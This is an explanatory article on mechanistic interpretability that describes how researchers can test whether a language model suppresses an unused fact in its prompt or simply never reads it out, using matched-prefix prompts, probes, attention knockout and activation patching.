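# Unused facts in a language model's context: how to test whether they are suppressed or simply not read out

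## How a fact reaches the answer, and four reasons it may go unused

A language model continues a prompt by computing a score for every possible next piece of text and building its answer piece by piece from those scores. Prompts usually contain more information than the answer needs. For example, given "Ana lives in Lisbon. Ana works as a nurse. The city where Ana lives is", a competent model continues with "Lisbon", an answer that doesn't reflect her job.

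Her job is an unused fact here because it is in the model's context but the correct answer does not depend on it. Some part of the network may have suppressed "nurse", or nothing may have carried the word from its own sentence to the place where the network computes the answer. The output is "Lisbon" in both cases, so telling them apart is a question for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a trained network performs.

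People often call such facts "retrieved", but they use the word for two different events. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages and places them in the prompt before the model runs. A model can also recall a fact from its weights, the numbers set during training. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They converted the network's internal representation of the subject into a ranking of words, took the top 50, and counted how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. In the middle and upper layers, close to half did. Completing the prompt takes only one attribute, but the network recalls dozens, so recall normally produces unused facts. Most of the evidence nevertheless concerns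 facts in the prompt, because researchers can choose those facts, swap them for others and know exactly what information the model was given.

### The parts that carry a fact

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer writes its negative, so a fact persists by default.

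Layers come in two types. Feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) work within one position, and only attention layers move content between positions. A position can receive content only from itself and earlier positions. In Ana's prompt the facts come before the question, so the network processes "nurse" the same way whether the question is about her city or her job.

An attention layer consists of attention heads that work in parallel, and each head makes two separable choices: where it looks and what it writes. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the output of a head at position *i* as

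$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ converts what the head reads there into what it writes. The weights come from a softmax. The head computes a raw score for each position, exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so the weights are all positive and sum to one. If a head could attend only to "Lisbon" and "nurse", with raw scores of 4 and 1, the weights would be about 0.95 and 0.05. "Nurse" gets little weight because "Lisbon" scored higher, and no part of the network has to suppress it for this to happen.

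Attention weights show only part of what a head does, though people are tempted to rely on them alone because they are easy to plot. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the weights alone leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, so a head can attend strongly to a word and write almost nothing. The weights also leave out direction. $W_{OV}$ can turn a word's content into a vector that points away from that word, and a high attention weight then means that the head makes the word less likely.

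The last token of the prompt is the answer position. There the network compares the final residual stream with one direction $u_t$ for each token *t* in its vocabulary, and the result is that token's logit, its score as a candidate for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is a sum as well:

$$\text{logit}(t) = x_{\text{start}} \cdot u_t + \sum_c o_c \cdot u_t$$

The vector $o_c$ is what component *c* (an attention head or a feed-forward layer) adds at the answer position, and $x_{\text{start}}$ is the vector that position started with. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Direct logit attribution means examining the terms separately. It captures what a component adds directly to the score but misses the effect it has by changing the input of later components.

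### Four stages

A fact that reaches the answer passes through four stages. First, the network encodes it at the positions where the prompt states it. Second, attention heads move its content to the answer position. Third, the content is present there, meaning one could decode it from the activations. Fourth, some component uses the content to raise or lower the logits of particular tokens.

The standard way to test whether information moves between two positions is attention knockout, which blocks that movement at chosen layers by setting the attention weights between the positions to zero. When Geva and colleagues stopped the answer position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which state what the prompt asks about the subject, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect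 came at earlier layers. In these models, information about the question reached the answer position before information about the subject.

A fact can reach the answer position indirectly, through another token. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) used prompts that assign objects to boxes and ask which box holds an object, such as the medicine. Blocking attention from the last token to "medicine" in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also blocking attention to the token right after "medicine" reduced it to 6%, although blocking that token alone reduced accuracy by only one point. Some of the information had evidently moved to the next token and reached the answer position from there. So a low attention weight on "nurse" at the answer position is poor evidence that Ana's job never arrived.

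Researchers test whether a fact is present with a probe, a small classifier trained to decode a stated piece of information from activations, and the result depends on what they train it to decode. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses three kinds of probe on the last token of a prompt about objects in boxes: one predicts which objects the text mentions, one the location of every object, and one only the contents of the box being asked about. Decoding "nurse" at the end of Ana's prompt would show that the word left a trace, but not that the model represents Ana as the nurse, because with only one person in the prompt a probe cannot tell the mention from the fact. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes probes that decode whole propositions, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). It also raises a general objection to probing, that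 detecting information doesn't show whether the network uses it.

### Four explanations

A fact can drop out at any point along this route. The simplest possibility is that it is not transported, and its content stays where the prompt stated it. This happens when the attention heads that feed the answer position attend to other tokens, or attend to the fact but write nothing about it.

A fact can also go unused because the model works it out too late. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) asked Google's open model Gemma-2 yes/no questions whose answers depended on a cue earlier in the prompt, such as whether a "bank" was a riverbank. Cutting attention to the cue lowered accuracy only in the first half of the layers. They interpret this to mean that the question's tokens collect information during a critical window in the middle of the network, and that anything the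 network works out about "bank" afterwards comes too late for the answer. If the window is general, unused facts that the network works out late should miss it too, but that is an extrapolation, because the questions in this study needed the cues.

"Not transported" is also a claim about one position. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, tracked the heads that copy from the prompt. They counted a head as retrieving only if the token it attended to most was in the relevant passage and matched the token the model produced next. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads met this condition at an average step, but 238 met it during at least one step. Ana's job might not be transported to the position where the model produces "Lisbon" but still reach a later position if the model goes on to write a second sentence about her.

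Alternatively, the fact is present at the answer position, but no later component responds to it in a way that changes the logits. This can happen because the residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and each head reads from a small part of them, so content can sit where nothing downstream picks it up. *Legible Failures* (2026) found something like this for facts that a model did need. On questions that models got wrong, a probe could still decode the right pairing better than chance, averaged over a model's failures, but the signal did not determine the output. How the network stores a fact may also matter. Experiments in *Slot Machines* (2026) suggest that a model's representation of a previously mentioned entity does not support general questions about that entity.

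A component may also cancel the fact. The fact's content arrives and would have raised the score for "nurse", but a component responds to that content by writing the opposite. The architecture permits this, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of it in trained weights. They found that some neurons read from a direction and write nearly its negative, and suggested that such neurons clear space in the stream for reuse. These weights show that deletion is possible, but not that it happens to facts the question doesn't ask about.

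The remaining explanation is that the fact does influence the logits, but other contributions outweigh it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found this pattern when Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, recalls facts from its weights. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a head that specialises in sports still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads raise the scores of many countries whoever the subject is. The right country wins because heads that respond to the subject and heads that promote countries in general both raise its score, while only the first group raises the score of "basketball". *InversionView* (2024), which decoded the information individual heads carry, reports results that fit this account, though it sampled only 25 heads. Both papers study recalled facts, and a fact stated in the prompt could behave differently.

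A fact that stays behind and a fact that arrives unread have something in common: its content never comes to affect the logits, and nothing opposes it. Both are forms of "not read out". Cancelling differs from them because a component has to respond to the fact in order to cancel it. The difference is easy to state in symbols. Suppose one changes Ana's job slightly inside the network, and $t_c$ is the resulting change in the answer's score that runs through component *c*. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, compares the net effect with the total activity behind it:

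$$\tau = \sum_c t_c, \qquad E = \sum_c t_c^2, \qquad R = \frac{\tau^2}{E}$$

If no component responds, every $t_c$ is zero, so τ and *E* are both zero and *R* is undefined. If one component contributes +4 and another −4, τ is again zero, but *E* is 32 and *R* is zero. Measuring only the net effect cannot distinguish these two cases. The formula is a first-order approximation, valid for small changes, and its result depends on how finely one divides the network. If the +4 and the −4 are in the same group, the cancellation can no longer be seen.

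The four explanations make different predictions for three experiments on Ana's prompt.

| Explanation | A probe for her job at the answer position | Changing "nurse" to "pilot" | Removing a suspected suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not transported | Stays at chance in every layer | Leaves the logits as they were | Has no effect on the score of "nurse" |
| Arrives unread | Succeeds in at least some layers | Leaves the logits as they were | Has no effect on the score of "nurse" |
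| Cancelled | Succeeds before the cancelling component acts, and may fail after it | Has little net effect while that component is intact | Raises the score of "nurse" |
| Outweighed | Succeeds | Moves score from "nurse" to "pilot", and the answer stays "Lisbon" | Has little effect, since no component writes against "nurse" |

Real results will be messier than the table. If cancelling is only partial, "nurse" keeps some influence, and the case looks like one where other contributions outweigh the fact. Two explanations can also hold at once in different heads. The last column requires the logit of "nurse" rather than its probability. Removing a head that supports "Lisbon" makes "nurse" more probable, because probabilities must sum to one, even if the head never acted on "nurse" and its removal leaves that logit unchanged.

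### What a correct answer leaves open

The answer alone does not reveal why a fact went unused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Lisbon" has a logit of 12 and "nurse" has a logit of 2 when no component uses Ana's job. If the job is not transported, or is transported but not read, "nurse" stays at 2. It also stays at 2 if one head adds 4 and another subtracts 4. If a head adds 4 and nothing opposes it, "nurse" rises to 6, but "Lisbon" is still about 400 times as probable. The model answers "Lisbon" in all four cases, and the logits distinguish only the last one, in which the fact is outweighed.

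Benchmarks of how models use context mostly evaluate the answer. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts contexts into three types. Gold contexts are relevant and agree with what the model has stored in its weights. Conflicting contexts are relevant but contradict that stored knowledge or the correct answer. Irrelevant contexts are ones the model should ignore.

The benchmark's three datasets all use the label "irrelevant", but they construct irrelevant contexts differently. In CounterFact, a set of simple factual statements, these contexts are unrelated facts drawn at random. In Natural Questions, each is the most relevant paragraph from the same Wikipedia page that lacks the answer, which makes it a far more plausible distractor. DRUID, a fact-checking set, uses evidence labelled by human annotators, and only 0.4% of its test items count as irrelevant.

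CUB's main score for an irrelevant context is 1 if the model gives the same answer as it gave with no context, and 0 otherwise. All four explanations predict a 1. A finer score measures the change in output token probabilities, so it can detect an influence too weak to change the answer, but it doesn't show whether an absent influence is due to silence or to cancellation. This isn't a fault in CUB, which is meant to compare techniques for making models use context better.

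In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) divide contexts more finely, into five classes, and give an example of each for the query "The capital of Germany is". They measure how much the logit of "Berlin" changes when the context comes before the query.

| Class of context | Example | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | A statement that Berlin is Germany's capital | +4.8 |
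| Counterfactual | A false statement that gives Munich as the capital | −2.6 |
| Related | A statement that Paris is France's capital | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant, shorter | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

These figures come from a single query, so their sizes deserve little weight. Still, a remark about computers lowers the score of "Berlin" even though it names no other capital, and across larger sets of questions such text also reduces accuracy. An unused fact can therefore change the score of the right answer as well as raise the score of its own word. Ana's example has so far left out the effect on the right answer.

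Ana's job fits none of the five classes exactly. In this scheme, related context concerns the same relation as the query but a different entity, and irrelevant context shares neither entity nor topic with the query. Ana's job concerns the same person but a different relation. The Natural Questions distractors in CUB are probably the closest match, since they are taken from the page that contains the answer. Results from sentences about computers may not carry over to facts about the person the query asks about, because the shared name makes attention heads more likely to attend to those facts.

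### Withholding a read and cancelling what was read

The literature uses "suppression" loosely, so it is unclear whether a low attention score counts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses "suppresses" to describe how the mere presence of context affects a model's behaviour. Models that answer a question correctly on its own often abandon that answer when an unrelated passage precedes it. Hagström and colleagues use the term for an experimenter's pruning of attention heads. Neither use implies that a component inside the model writes against a fact.

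One small, well-studied circuit shows both suppression and reduced readout. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that does not repeat. Heads called Name Movers attend to a name and copy it to the output. Other heads, called S-Inhibition Heads, respond to the second "John" and alter the vector from which the Name Movers compute their attention scores, so that the Name Movers attend to "Mary" over "John". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) summarises the effect as "effectively removing duplicated tokens from consideration". This is fair if "removing" is not taken to mean deletion, since the content of "John" stays in the residual stream at its own position and the Name Movers read less of it.

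Two further heads, the Negative Name Movers, attend to a name and lower its logit. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' direct contribution to the output with their activity on a sentence with unrelated names, the lead of "Mary" over "John" grew. So in this circuit, the heads mainly lower the logit of the correct name. The researchers speculate that this keeps the model from being overconfident. Finding a head that suppresses a fact is therefore no evidence that the fact goes unused.

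From here on, withholding means that the relevant attention heads give a fact little weight and so read little of it, either because another component shifted their attention away or because another position scored higher. Cancelling means that the heads read the fact and a component then wrote output that counteracts it. Only cancelling counts as suppression, and a low attention score is at most a sign of withholding.

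This narrow use of "suppression" separates two cases that leave different traces, although one could also apply the word to the S-Inhibition Heads, which respond to the repeated name and reduce its influence. If no route carries the fact to the answer position, a probe there should find nothing. A probe should find the fact if it arrives and a component then cancels it, but only in the layers before that component acts.

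Disabling the S-Inhibition Heads' influence on the Name Movers narrows the lead of "Mary" over "John". Removing a component that cancels "John" would be expected to do the same, so the score alone can't distinguish the two cases. Researchers also have to check whether the removal changed where other heads attend or took away a negative contribution from a head that was already reading the fact.

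## Holding the text constant while the question changes

To find out why a model doesn't use a fact, researchers need to compare that case with one where it does. If the two cases have different texts, any difference in the results could come from the texts. The matched-prefix design avoids this problem by keeping the text that states the facts identical and changing only the question after it, so that the correct answer depends on Ana's job under one question but not the other.

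Here the prefix is everything that comes before the question. "Matched-prefix" is not a settled term, and "prefix" has other meanings in this literature. Kukreja and colleagues use "prefix" for unrelated text placed before a fixed query, so they vary the part that this design holds constant. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, use it for the opening part of a model's own written reasoning.

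### Why a later question cannot change how the model encodes a fact

The design relies on causal attention, the rule that no position can read from a later one. Let $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ be the tokens of the prompt, and let $x_p^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream at position *p* after layer ℓ. Before the first layer, this vector depends only on the token $w_p$ and its position. Each layer then computes

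$$x_p^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\left(x_1^{(\ell-1)}, \ldots, x_p^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

because the attention heads at *p* read from positions 1 to *p*, and the feed-forward layers read only from *p*. If each vector on the right depends only on tokens up to its own position, the vector on the left depends only on tokens up to *p*. This is true before the first layer, so it is true after the first layer, and the same step applies to every later layer:

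$$x_p^{(\ell)} = G_\ell(w_1, \ldots, w_p)$$

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) uses the same constraint, expressed in terms of information. Once the earlier text is known, the activations at its positions carry no information about what follows.

Two prompts that share their first *n* tokens have identical activations at those *n* positions in every layer. A probe at a word in the shared text, such as "nurse", must give the same result under both questions, so reporting it as two results would count one measurement twice.

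So if the model uses her job under one question and not the other, the difference must arise at the question or after it. This rules out suppression by a component that erases the job at the job's own position, since that component would erase it under both questions. All four explanations remain possible, because each can apply after the question begins.

A fact's encoding may still matter, even though it is guaranteed to be the same in both runs. The network may store the fact in a form that later components can use more easily for one question than for the other.

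The proof only requires that no position depends on later ones, so it also covers models that process text from left to right without attention. It does not cover models such as BERT, in which every token can attend to every other token, so "nurse" could be encoded differently for each question.

The shared text must also produce the same tokens. Tokenizers sometimes merge characters across a boundary, so changing the start of the question can change the last token of the facts. A quick check is to compare the activations over the shared text, which should agree to within rounding error.

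A second risk is reading the wrong position. Questions of different lengths need padding (filler tokens) when they run in one batch, and some tokenizers put it on the left. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found that their early code had misplaced the answer position for this reason. Gemma-2-9B appeared to name the first letter of a word correctly only 9.8% of the time, but it was right every time when it generated text without batching.

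Researchers often want to ask many questions about one text. If they put the questions one after another, each later question can attend to the earlier ones, so the prompts no longer match. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) describes a way to avoid this in a single pass. The method labels every token with its question and blocks attention between different questions, while letting all of them attend to the shared context.

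### What changes when the question comes first

If the question precedes the facts, the guarantee no longer holds. The position of "nurse" can attend to the question, so the network could mark Ana's job as irrelevant as soon as it processes the word. A difference in how the model uses the fact might then begin at the fact's own position.

Acharya and colleagues tested whether an earlier question changes how models encode a word's spelling. In 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they trained probes to decode properties such as a word's last letter from the word's own tokens. In their main experiment, putting "The last letter of" before the word raised the probe's accuracy by about six percentage points on average, compared with a neutral sentence. The increase appeared in all 16 models, so it looked as if they were preparing to answer the question.

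The two prompts also differed in their other opening words, however, so the researchers ran a follow-up whose success criteria they had fixed in advance. It used three prompts:

- *The last letter of the word "cat" is*, in which the question comes before the word
- *In the word "cat", the last letter is*, in which the word comes before the question
- *The word "cat" appears in this sentence*, which contains no question

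In the last two prompts, the word's tokens cannot encode any question. Even so, changing "The word" to "In the word" raised accuracy by 4.1 points. Putting the question first added another 2.1 points, but only 11 of the 16 models showed this further increase, and the criteria required 12. For questions about a word's most frequent letter, the two effects were about equal, at 2.0 and 1.9 points. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the models are sensitive to whatever text precedes the word, and that a question has no measurable effect beyond this.

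The result for word length, which was outside the main test, is less clear. Putting the question first added 8.9 points, with an increase in all 16 models, while changing the opening words added 6.3 points, so an early question may matter for some properties. Either way, the text has to be identical, even when the question is kept away from the facts, because changing a couple of ordinary words before a fact also changes its encoding.

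Ok and Lee tested how the order of a prompt affects accuracy by giving 21 models multiple-choice reading tests in two orders. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first, followed by the question and the answer options. It fell to 54.5% when the passage came last, almost the same as with no passage. When the passage comes last, the option tokens precede it, so they can't encode which option it supports. The answer position can attend to both the options and the passage, but all the matching has to happen there.

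They also tested two other explanations. If models did worse with the options first because they had seen the passage-first order more often in training, examples in the options-first order should help, but five examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. If models forgot the options while reading the passage, they should be worse at repeating them when the passage came last, but they were slightly more accurate.

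Several interventions support their explanation. Copying the option tokens' activations from a passage-first run into a passage-last run raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage, which lets the repeated tokens attend to it, raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Neither closed the 14.7-point gap, so some of the order effect remains unexplained.

In prompts with the passage first, blocking attention from the options to the passage lowered accuracy to 42.5%. The models reached 54.5% with the passage last, even though the options can't attend to it in that order either. The block therefore also lowers accuracy in some other way, and the drop probably overstates how much the models depend on the options attending to the passage.

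Ok and Lee also ran a test closer to Ana's case, with one relevant passage, four distractor passages and no answer options. Putting the question before the passages instead of after them lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by about 15 points. With the question first, the passages' tokens could encode their relevance to it, but the question's tokens could no longer encode anything from the passages. That loss may have outweighed any benefit from the passages' tokens encoding relevance.

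Putting the question before the text makes unused facts harder to study, because models may encode the facts differently for each question and often answer less accurately.

### A set of prompts for Ana

A full test needs more than two prompts. Each prompt below begins with "Ana lives in Lisbon.", followed by one of three versions of the second sentence and one of two questions. The city question is "The city where Ana lives, in one word:" and the job question is "The job that Ana works, in one word:".

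| Condition | Second sentence | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | Ana works as a nurse. | Job | nurse |
| Unused | Ana works as a nurse. | City | Lisbon |
| Needed, swapped | Ana works as a pilot. | Job | pilot |
| Unused, swapped | Ana works as a pilot. | City | Lisbon |
| Absent, job question | Ana waited for a while. | Job | None in the text |
| Absent, city question | Ana waited for a while. | City | Lisbon |

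Both questions now end in "in one word:" rather than "is", as in the earlier example, "The city where Ana lives is". If the job question ended in "is", a model would probably continue with "a" rather than "nurse", so the two questions would have different kinds of token at the answer position. Each question also repeats one verb from the facts.

Comparing "needed" with "unused" isolates the effect of the question, because the activations are identical up to the end of the second sentence. The other kinds of comparison in the set don't guarantee this, because they change the facts, so the activations can differ from the first changed word onwards.

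Comparing "unused" with "unused, swapped" shows whether the job's value affects the answer when the question is about her city. The logits of "nurse", "pilot" and "Lisbon" matter most here because the answer itself will usually stay the same. If the logits don't move, the job's value has no net effect on them, although one component could still be cancelling another.

The same swap under the job question is a positive control, since there it should change the answer. If changing "nurse" to "pilot" has no effect, the model isn't using the sentence even when it should, and the lack of an effect under the city question means little.

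One number can combine the two swaps. For each question, let Δ be the amount by which the lead of "nurse" over "pilot" grows, in logits, when the text states "nurse" instead of "pilot". Task selectivity is then

$$S = \Delta_{\text{job}} - \Delta_{\text{city}}$$

As an invented example, if the lead grows by 20 under the job question and by 1 under the city question, *S* is 19. A question about jobs may raise the scores of all job words, whatever the text states. This affects "nurse" and "pilot" in much the same way, so measuring the lead of one over the other removes this effect. Both values of Δ still need reporting, because the unused fact can have a small but real influence even when *S* is high.

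However, if any mention of a job lowers the score of "Lisbon" by the same amount, swapping one job for another won't reveal the effect. Comparing "unused" with "absent, city question" will, because the neutral sentence contains no job. The neutral sentence has the same number of tokens as the sentence it replaces if each word is one token, which researchers must check for the model they use.

Equal length matters because adding or deleting a sentence shifts the question's position and changes how many tokens share the model's attention. Kukreja and colleagues add text before the query, so their measurements include these effects as well as the effect of the text's content.

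"Ana waited for a while" also keeps her name. A sentence about the weather would remove a mention of Ana as well as her job, so the comparison could not separate the two effects. But no sentence is perfectly neutral. The remark about computers, for example, lowered the score of "Berlin". Using several neutral sentences makes a result less likely to depend on any one of them.

"Absent, job question" has no correct answer. It measures how likely the model is to guess "nurse" when the text doesn't mention a job.

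A real experiment would repeat the set with many names, cities and jobs, assigned independently. If every nurse in the data lived in Lisbon, the job would be evidence about the city and no longer an unused fact. Such links are easy to introduce by accident. To get enough examples of each answer in a letter-counting task, Acharya and colleagues at first sampled words in a way that gave longer words higher counts. Word length alone then predicted the right count 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common count.

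### What the design controls for and what it doesn't

The matched-prefix design compares how the model uses "nurse" when the question requires it and when it doesn't. The fact's wording, length, position in the prompt and encoding are the same under both questions, so none of them can explain a difference in use. A simpler experiment would compare "nurse" with "Lisbon" in a single prompt where the question requires only "Lisbon", but those words also differ in meaning, frequency and distance from the answer position.

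The remaining confounds all come from the question or from what the model already knows.

The most obvious confound is that one question may repeat a word from the relevant sentence, which gives attention heads something to match. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that when a question described an item without repeating any of its content words, models answered correctly at least nine times in ten if the item was about a thousand tokens back, but almost never if it was 32,000 or more tokens back. In a long prompt, the job could therefore look unused only because the city question repeated a word from the text and the job question didn't. Ana's prompts are much too short for an effect this large, but balancing the shared words is easy, and trying several phrasings of each question also helps.

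A question might also have effects unrelated to the fact it requires. Acharya and colleagues used two further prompts to separate these effects. One was *Consider the word "cat". The answer is*, which signals that an answer comes next without naming a property. The other asked about a different property of the same word. The researchers then measured how well a probe at the answer position could decode the original property.

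For a word's last letter, about 70% of the improvement over a neutral sentence required a question about the last letter, and a question about a different property contributed only 8%. For the most frequent letter, the shares were 40% and 38%. So even in the same models, the effect of a question can be specific for one property and fairly general for another. These shares are approximate because the researchers chose the best layer separately for each prompt. In the Ana example, the equivalent control is a question that needs neither fact, such as one about her age.

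The format of the answer can matter as much as the content of the question. Wang and Zhu gave models the first 10% of a written solution to a maths problem, then either sampled eight free continuations or added a phrase that forced the model to state a final answer immediately. With Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, at least six of the eight free continuations were correct for 70% of the problems, but the forced answers were correct for only 34%.

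Wang and Zhu conclude that the model has the answer before it can state it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this comparison, because a free continuation also gives the model room to work out the rest of the solution. Their comparison of forcing phrases is better evidence about the effect of format. The gap between free and forced answers was 39 to 45 points with phrases that asked for the answer in a mathematical box, and 56 to 94 points with phrases that didn't. The phrases all followed the same partial solutions, so their wording alone changed how much the model appeared to know. If the city question called for one word and the job question for a full sentence, that difference in format could also affect whether the model appeared to know Ana's job.

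Question length is also part of format. A longer question puts more tokens between the facts and the answer position, and gives the model more positions at which to collect information. Using questions with the same number of tokens and the same final token removes most of this difference.

The difficulty of the two questions is harder to equalise. If a question requires an extra step of reasoning, the model may fail to use a fact it needs, and this can look like correctly leaving the fact out. Researchers can keep only the items for which the model answers both questions correctly, but the results then apply only to questions the model can handle.

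The number of candidate answers in the text affects what the model has to do. Ana's prompt contains one city, so a model can answer the city question by finding the only city, without working out who lives there. If the text also contained a second person with a different job and no city, only the job question would require matching an answer to a person. Giving the second person a different city too would make the questions comparable.

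The number of possible answers also affects the scoring. Acharya and colleagues tried counting a generated answer as correct if the right letter or number appeared early in it. This worked for questions about letters, but not for questions with only two or three possible answers, because almost any output containing a digit would count as correct.

Listing the possible answers in only one condition causes another problem. Suppose a researcher adds "Options: nurse, pilot" to the job question but not to the city question. "Nurse" then occurs twice in the job prompt, and the model can copy it from the list next to the answer position. The options should appear under both questions or under neither.

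Finally, the model may already know the fact. If the text states that Paris is in France, a model can answer "France" without using the text, and matching the text won't show which source the answer came from. Invented people reduce this problem, but a model may still associate certain names with certain jobs. The "absent, job question" condition estimates the size of this bias. Stating something that contradicts what the model knows is a more direct test, because the answer then shows whether the model relied on the text or on prior knowledge.

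### Changing an instruction instead of the question

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) keeps the context and the query the same and changes only the instruction. In a typical example, the context states that the capital of France is London, and the query is "What is the capital of France?" The correct answer is "Paris" if the instruction tells the model to ignore the context, and "London" if it tells the model to use only the context.

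Their prompts place the context first, then the instruction, then the query. The context therefore has identical activations in both conditions, as the matched-prefix design requires, but the query's activations differ because its tokens can attend to the instruction. Any difference in how the model treats "London" must begin at the instruction or later, possibly while the model processes the query.

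The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples so that it followed both instructions reliably. They then used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another and measures the change in the answer. They patched the outputs of the attention layers at the last token of the prompt, with three kinds of prompt pair that correspond closely to comparisons in Ana's set:

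| What differs between the two prompts | What stays the same | What the patching is meant to locate |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | The context and the query | The choice between context and memory |
| The country in the query | The context and the instruction to ignore it | The answer from memory |
| The city stated in the context | The query and the instruction to use the context | The answer from the context |

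When only the instruction differed, patching layers 12 to 16 switched the answer between "Paris" and "London" in either direction. The answer from the context became likely only after layer 24. Minder and colleagues infer that the earlier layers bring in the choice between the two sources, and that later layers load the answer from the chosen source.

They then looked for this choice in a single direction of the residual stream at layer 16. For a direction *u* of length one, the matrix $P = uu^\top$ extracts the part of a vector that lies along *u*. They replaced that part in one run with the corresponding part from the run with the opposite instruction:

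$$\tilde{h} = (I - P)\,h_{\text{target}} + P\,h_{\text{source}}$$

Here $h_{\text{target}}$ is the vector in the run they changed, and $h_{\text{source}}$ is the vector from the other run. The replacement changes only the component along *u*. They chose *u* so that this replacement made the model give the other run's answer. They used only pairs for which the model had followed both instructions correctly, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to have produced the result.

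To test the direction, they deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value along *u* to 6 to make the model answer from the context, or to −6 to make it answer from memory. They counted a pair as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both settings. The model succeeded on 83% of pairs, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. The same direction worked in the version of the model without their fine-tuning, which succeeded on 73% of pairs. This suggests that fine-tuning made use of a direction the model already had. They found directions with a similar effect in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

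A single number can thus largely determine whether a model uses a statement in its context, but the same number may not determine whether it uses Ana's job. "London" is a possible answer that an instruction excludes, whereas "nurse" can't answer a question about a city, and nothing in the prompt tells the model to ignore it. The study shows how a model chooses between two competing answers, but a model may be able to leave out an irrelevant fact without making such a choice.

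The results also don't settle whether the model withholds the excluded answer or cancels it. If later layers load only the chosen answer, as the researchers suggest, the model is withholding the other one. But the researchers also call layer 24 an "inhibition" layer. In pairs whose queries named different countries, patching layers 13 to 18 made the other run's answer likely in the middle of the network, but it then became unlikely again unless they also patched layer 24.

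The patched answer's probability could fall because of cancelling, with layer 24 writing against that answer. It could also fall because of competition, if the unpatched layer 24 adds the original answer. The method tracks probabilities, which fall in both cases. Measuring the patched answer's logit before and after layer 24 would help distinguish the two.

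## Testing whether the unused fact is available

Before looking for a component that suppresses an unused fact, researchers test whether the fact is available, meaning that they can decode it from the model's activations. If the model never encoded Ana's job, it would have nothing to suppress, and the missing encoding would explain why its answer about her city leaves out "nurse".

The matched-prefix design already provides part of this test. If the model answers "nurse" to the job question without guessing, the activations over the shared text must have contained her job, and those activations are the same under the city question. The same inference does not work for facts recalled from the weights, because a model that can name a company's founder when asked may not have recalled the founder while completing a prompt about the company's owner.

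### A layer and a position

A claim that a fact is available should specify a layer and a position. In "Ana works as a nurse", the vector at "nurse" encodes little except that word before the first layer, so a probe for Ana's job will succeed there in almost any model. A probe at "Ana" can do no better than guessing, because the vector there doesn't depend on the words that follow.

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) reports a small experiment with seven facts and two models. For prompts such as "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?", it measured how far patching a single position switched the model's preference between "Pepper" and "Rocky". Patching the name switched the preference completely until the late layers, presumably because information about the name had reached later positions by then. Patching the subject had no effect at any layer. *How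 do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) found that the token right after an entity's name also encodes which attribute belongs to that entity, so a probe confined to the name can miss some of this information.

The answer position is the most informative place to probe for an unused fact, because a successful probe there rules out the explanation that the fact never reached that position.

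### Training a probe

A linear probe for Ana's job gives each possible job *k* a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$. For a residual stream vector *x*, it predicts

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot x + b_k)}{\sum_m \exp(w_m \cdot x + b_m)}$$

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a few thousand prompts about invented people, assign their jobs independently of their names and cities, and end every prompt with the city question.
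2. Run the model on each prompt and save the vector at the answer position after every layer, labelled with the person's job.
3. For each layer, fit the weights on one part of the data so that the probe gives the correct job a high probability. A penalty on large weights reduces overfitting.
4. Choose the layer and the size of the penalty on a second part of the data.
5. Measure accuracy on a third part, with names, cities and sentence wordings that don't occur in the other two.

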